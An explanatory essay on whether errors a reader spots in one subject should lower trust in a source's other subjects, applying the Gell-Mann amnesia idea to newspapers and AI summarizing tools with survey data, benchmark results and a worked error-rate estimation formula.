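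*Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* questions whether newspapers are so bad on the subjects experts know. The blogger has a doctorate in geometry and works with biologists who study body clocks, and has found leading newspapers accurate on both. For example, the blogger's colleagues loved a *New York Times* feature on body clocks. The claim covers only leading newspapers and non-political subjects, and the blogger discloses a close relationship with a journalist. Crichton's evidence was no better, since he also relied on his own reading and a friend's.

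The blogger suspects that experts magnify small faults. If they do, the error rate they report in their own field is too high, and so is any estimate for other fields based on it. The post also cites a 2012 study of news stories about 41 medical trials, which found "spin" in the coverage of 21, mostly of the same kind as in the press release or the research paper's abstract. If an exaggeration began with the researchers, it is evidence about medical press releases but only weak evidence about the newspaper's foreign news.

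If errors should reduce trust in a source's other subjects, accuracy should increase it. In *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite*, Cook describes hearing a new podcast get its statistics mostly right and then trusting it more on other subjects. Someone who counts only the errors will end up distrusting every source they read for long enough. But a reader commenting on the post pointed out that playwrights such as David Mamet include accurate technical details early on to win the audience's confidence. AI tools that handle names and numbers well can win readers' confidence in the same way, without anyone intending it.

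Readers' behaviour also has explanations other than amnesia. Karnofsky, in *Gell-Mann Earworms*, imagines the opposite condition, in which a reader constantly thinks "I can't trust this". Karnofsky tries to live this way by studying fewer topics in more depth, answering most questions about the news with "I don't know", and not taking offence at anyone's reported words without at least an hour of research. Few people have time for that. Many may carry on reading the foreign news while believing only part of it, and an observer could not tell them from people who had forgotten the bad science story.

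### Are scientists kinder to coverage of other fields?

Dunwoody and Scott (1982), in *Scientists as Mass Media Sources*, surveyed scientists about their dealings with the press. The scientists rated coverage of other fields more favourably than coverage of their own. Guthrie (1992), in *Attitudes of Oak Ridge (Martin Marietta Energy Systems, Inc.) Scientists and Engineers*, asked employees of that company similar questions. The company ran a national laboratory and two other sites in Tennessee for the US Department of Energy. Of the 800 people who received the questionnaire, 470 replied.

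| "Newspapers do a good job of reporting …" | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| science in my field | 25.1% | 55.5% |
| science outside my field | 29.3% | 47.3% |

If these answers had come from two separate groups of 470 people, the four-point gap in agreement could easily be due to chance, but the eight-point gap in disagreement probably wouldn't be. The same people answered both questions, which should make both gaps somewhat more reliable.

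Guthrie also gives average scores, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), of 5.58 for the respondents' own fields and 4.70 for other fields. These make the difference look much larger, but the 5.58 is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Even if everyone who disagreed did so strongly, everyone who agreed did so only mildly, and the rest were neutral, the average would be 5.4.

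Neither survey shows that scientists are biased when they rate newspaper coverage of other fields more favorably than coverage of their own. Their ratings would be mistaken only if newspapers covered those other fields no better, and neither survey compared the stories with the facts. The Oak Ridge respondents worked for one company at a few sites, so their fields were not typical of science as a whole. Local newspapers may have reported medicine or space better than nuclear engineering.

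A careful reader would also tend to judge reporting on other fields less harshly than reporting on their own. A physicist who thinks newspapers report physics terribly should guess that their biology stories are somewhere between terrible and average, unless she has reason to think they report every science equally badly. The Oak Ridge answers fit this pattern better than they fit amnesia. If respondents had forgotten the bad stories in their own fields, they should have had a fairly good opinion of the rest, but far more disagreed than agreed that newspapers reported other sciences well.

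The pattern also reverses when scientists judge stories about their own work. The scientists in Phillip Tichenor's Minnesota study thought much better of the articles that quoted them than of science news in general. Sharon Dunwoody, Dominique Brossard and Anthony Dudo found something similar decades later. In Live Science's *Do Scientists and Journalists Get Along?*, Dunwoody says that scientists often think the press covers their own work well, but that this doesn't improve their opinion of science coverage as a whole.

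Unlike Crichton's readers, who ignore the errors they have just noticed when they turn the page, these scientists seem to ignore their good experience with coverage of their own work when they judge other stories. This may be reasonable, because a reporter who writes about a scientist's work has usually interviewed that scientist, who can correct misunderstandings during the conversation. The scientist can't do this for a story about a rival laboratory. Similarly, the engineer gives an AI tool more help in her own field if she writes careful instructions for engineering reports but only a one-line request for tax rulings.

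### One model, many subjects

Crichton's argument seems to apply better to an AI tool than to a newspaper, because one model writes about every subject. If it tends to drop words like "probably" from engineering reports, it may well drop them from tax rulings too.

A model's training data is better on some subjects than on others. Models make more errors on facts that are rarely mentioned in that data, so a model should do worse in fields full of such facts. Retrieval also affects which fields have more errors, because the same model may be given excellent pages on a common illness and nothing useful on a local building code.

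*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested how 36 models' knowledge varied by field. Its 6,000 questions covered business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each had a short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. One question was which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case. The models had no documents or search tools, and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

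The main score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, which means it answered about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39%) but also got about 49% wrong, because it guessed more often. These figures are out of date. By September 2026, the top score on the leaderboard was 44, and the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly.

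Even these newer figures don't show how often AI summaries are wrong, because the models had no source text and the questions were deliberately hard. The comparison between fields is more useful. No model in the original test was best in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall, so a scientist who tested it only on science would have overrated it.

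To use her 10%, the engineer needs to know the correlation, *r*, between AI tools' error rates in engineering and in tax law. A tool's rate in one field is enough to work out its rate in the other if *r* is 1, but is no help if *r* is 0.

The rankings that Jackson and colleagues describe rule out both a perfect correlation between all the fields and no correlation at all, though they aren't enough to calculate *r*. If *r* were 1 for every pair of fields, the same model would have led in all six. If the fields were unrelated and each of the 36 models had an equal chance of leading in each, we would expect five or six different leaders. The chance of only three, as in this test, would be less than 1 in 500. Models that score well in one field therefore tend to score well in others.

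*r* also depends on which tools are compared. Suppose tools' overall error rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and each tool's rate in any one field differs from its overall rate with a standard deviation of two points. Then *r* is 3² / (3² + 2²), or about 0.7. Among the best tools, overall rates might have a standard deviation of one point, and *r* would be 1² / (1² + 2²), or 0.2. A correlation from a test of 36 very different models is therefore probably too high for someone choosing among the leading ones.

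Tests of AI summaries also show differences between fields, but the field isn't the only cause. Even within health, the two studies of Google's AI Overviews reached very different results, partly because they used different questions and checkers. The engineer should therefore compare summaries of similar documents, made in the same way and checked by the same standard.

She can also look at what caused the errors. In all four errors in her sample, the tool had the report but misstated its contents. None came from a lack of knowledge about rivers, so errors like these are more likely to recur in tax summaries than a wrong fact recalled from memory. For such errors, *r* may be higher than a test of memorized facts would suggest.

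Even a model's wording habits can affect some fields more than others. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, broadened the conclusions of far more medical abstracts than non-medical ones. Tax rulings are full of exceptions, so a model may have more qualifiers to drop when summarizing them than when summarizing engineering reports.

The engineer can't count on a warning when the model reaches a subject it handles poorly. Yona and colleagues reviewed how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a typical confidence measure scores the right answer higher 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their simulation of a model near the bottom of that range, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones.

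### How do people generalize from an AI's mistakes?

Most people who see an AI tool make a mistake have no estimate of *r* and must rely on their own sense of which tasks are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

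For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. The researchers therefore used a small language model trained on earlier answers to search for pairs that would change people's minds. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to make people doubt the AI's answer about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy had little effect on their confidence in its arithmetic.

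People saw the two answers moments apart, so they had no time to forget the first, although the result resembles Crichton's amnesia. They thought the answers in most pairs were unrelated. They were also more willing to learn from errors than from successes, the reverse of what Crichton described.

People misjudged the AI when two tasks looked related to them but were not equally easy for it. Llama 2, an older model, solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. It also answered an economics question correctly but got a simple sum wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the AI would get the other question right.

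For this reason, a better model can make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers, but one who sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus may also trust it with single-variable problems, which it will get wrong.

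The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. When wrong and right answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, they fitted GPT-4 worst, because people were too confident in it. The gap in the second case was small, since GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392. All eight models are now old.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the diagram correctly.

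People who had seen the tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If they expected it to keep failing at the same rate, they should have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one failure and five, the highest sensible bid fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six. Some of this caution was reasonable, because ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, but the number of failures still affected their bids surprisingly little.

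Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. However, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more, as measured by a questionnaire. They also cite earlier experiments, including one by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought an AI less accurate after it failed an "easy" task than after it failed a "hard" one. Experts risk making the same judgment because much of their own field seems easy to them. The engineer would never confuse recommending a pumping station with recommending a study of one, so this mistake may make the tool look worse to her than an equally bad one about tax.

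Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust in AI models. Trust had not changed for 49%, while 20% trusted the models slightly less and 31% much less.

The 49% may not all have forgotten about errors, since only 68% of the users were sure that they had met a hallucination themselves, and some had never trusted the models much. A few of those who lost trust seem to have done so during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One of them was worried about having had many texts summarized. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to users in general.

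The survey had no direct question about whether an error in one subject affected trust in another, but some answers are relevant. About 11% of users said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions but would never trust it on important, complex ones, especially in areas they knew nothing about. This user trusted ChatGPT least on unfamiliar subjects, where Crichton's newspaper readers trust too easily.

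### Estimating the error rate in another field

The engineer can combine her own result with the average for similar tools:

new-field estimate = average + *r* × (own-field rate − average)

If similar tools get 4% of claims wrong on average, her tool's rate of 10% is six percentage points higher. If *r* is 0.3, her tool's estimated error rate on tax is 4% + 0.3 × 6%, or 5.8%. If *r* is 0.8, it is 8.8%. Crichton's advice amounts to assuming *r* is 1, which gives 10%. A reader who forgets the errors is in effect assuming *r* is 0, which gives 4%.

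The formula assumes that both fields have the same average error rate and the same spread of error rates across tools. It also assumes that the 10% is exact, that the 4% is based on the same definition of an error, and that the company hasn't changed the tool's model since the check. The correlation should come from data on tools like hers doing similar work.

The average must cover many tools, not just hers. If she knew her own tool's average error rate across fields, a high rate in engineering would imply a somewhat lower rate in the others. For example, if the tool got 4% of claims wrong across six equally common fields, including engineering, and 10% wrong in engineering, the other five would average only 2.8%.

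**A noisy result.** The 10% is far from exact, because the engineer's 40 claims were worth only about 25 independent ones. To see how much weight they deserve, suppose that similar tools' true error rates in engineering average 4%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the rates follow a beta distribution, this average should count for as much as 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.03² − 1, or about 42, checked claims. The engineer's best estimate for her own field is then a weighted average:

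(42 × 4% + 25 × 10%) / (42 + 25) = 6.2%

She should use this 6.2% in the transfer formula instead of the 10%. The table shows how much difference the correction makes. The last row assumes she found 10% of claims wrong in a sample ten times as large.

| Evidence from engineering | Own-field estimate | Tax estimate if *r* = 0.3 | Tax estimate if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% treated as exact | 10% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
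| 4 errors in 40 claims | 6.2% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 40 errors in 400 claims | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

With only 40 claims, even a strong correlation raises the estimate for tax by less than two points. Crichton's reader has only one bad newspaper story, which should usually raise the estimate by even less.

The correction also requires the correlation between tools' *true* error rates. A correlation calculated from small tests will be too low, because chance variation in the test results hides part of the relationship. Using that lower correlation with the weighted average would correct for the same chance variation twice.

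**An unusually hard field.** If similar tools do worse on tax than on engineering, the estimate should start from the tax average:

new-field estimate = new-field average + *r* × (own-field rate − own-field average)

Suppose similar tools get 7% of tax claims and 4% of engineering claims wrong. With her corrected rate of 6.2%, the estimate for tax is about 7.7% if *r* is 0.3 and 8.8% if *r* is 0.8. In this example, the difficulty of tax affects the estimate more than what she learned about her own tool.

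Her own field may instead be the hard one. If similar tools averaged a 9% error rate in engineering, a rate of 10%, even if measured exactly, would be only one percentage point worse than average. With a 4% average for tax and an *r* of 0.8, the estimate for tax would be 4.8%. Crichton leaves this possibility out of his argument. If every newspaper struggles with physics, a bad physics story is a poor reason to distrust one newspaper's foreign reporting.

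Error rates may also vary more between tools in a hard field. If so, she should multiply *r* by the standard deviation of tools' error rates in the new field divided by the standard deviation in her own. For example, if the standard deviation is five percentage points in tax and three in engineering, her own field, an *r* of 0.3 becomes a multiplier of 0.5.

Nobody has published these averages and correlations for summaries of tax rulings, so the engineer would have to guess them. A few direct checks of tax claims may help her more. Under the assumptions used for the table, and with equal averages in both fields, her 40 engineering claims give her as much information about the tax error rate as 13 independent tax claims would if *r* is 0.8, but only as much as one or two would if *r* is 0.3. Even if she knew her tool's exact error rate in engineering, an *r* of 0.3 would make that only as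 informative as about four tax claims. In that case, she would get better evidence from a tax adviser who checked five claims, each from a different summary chosen at random.
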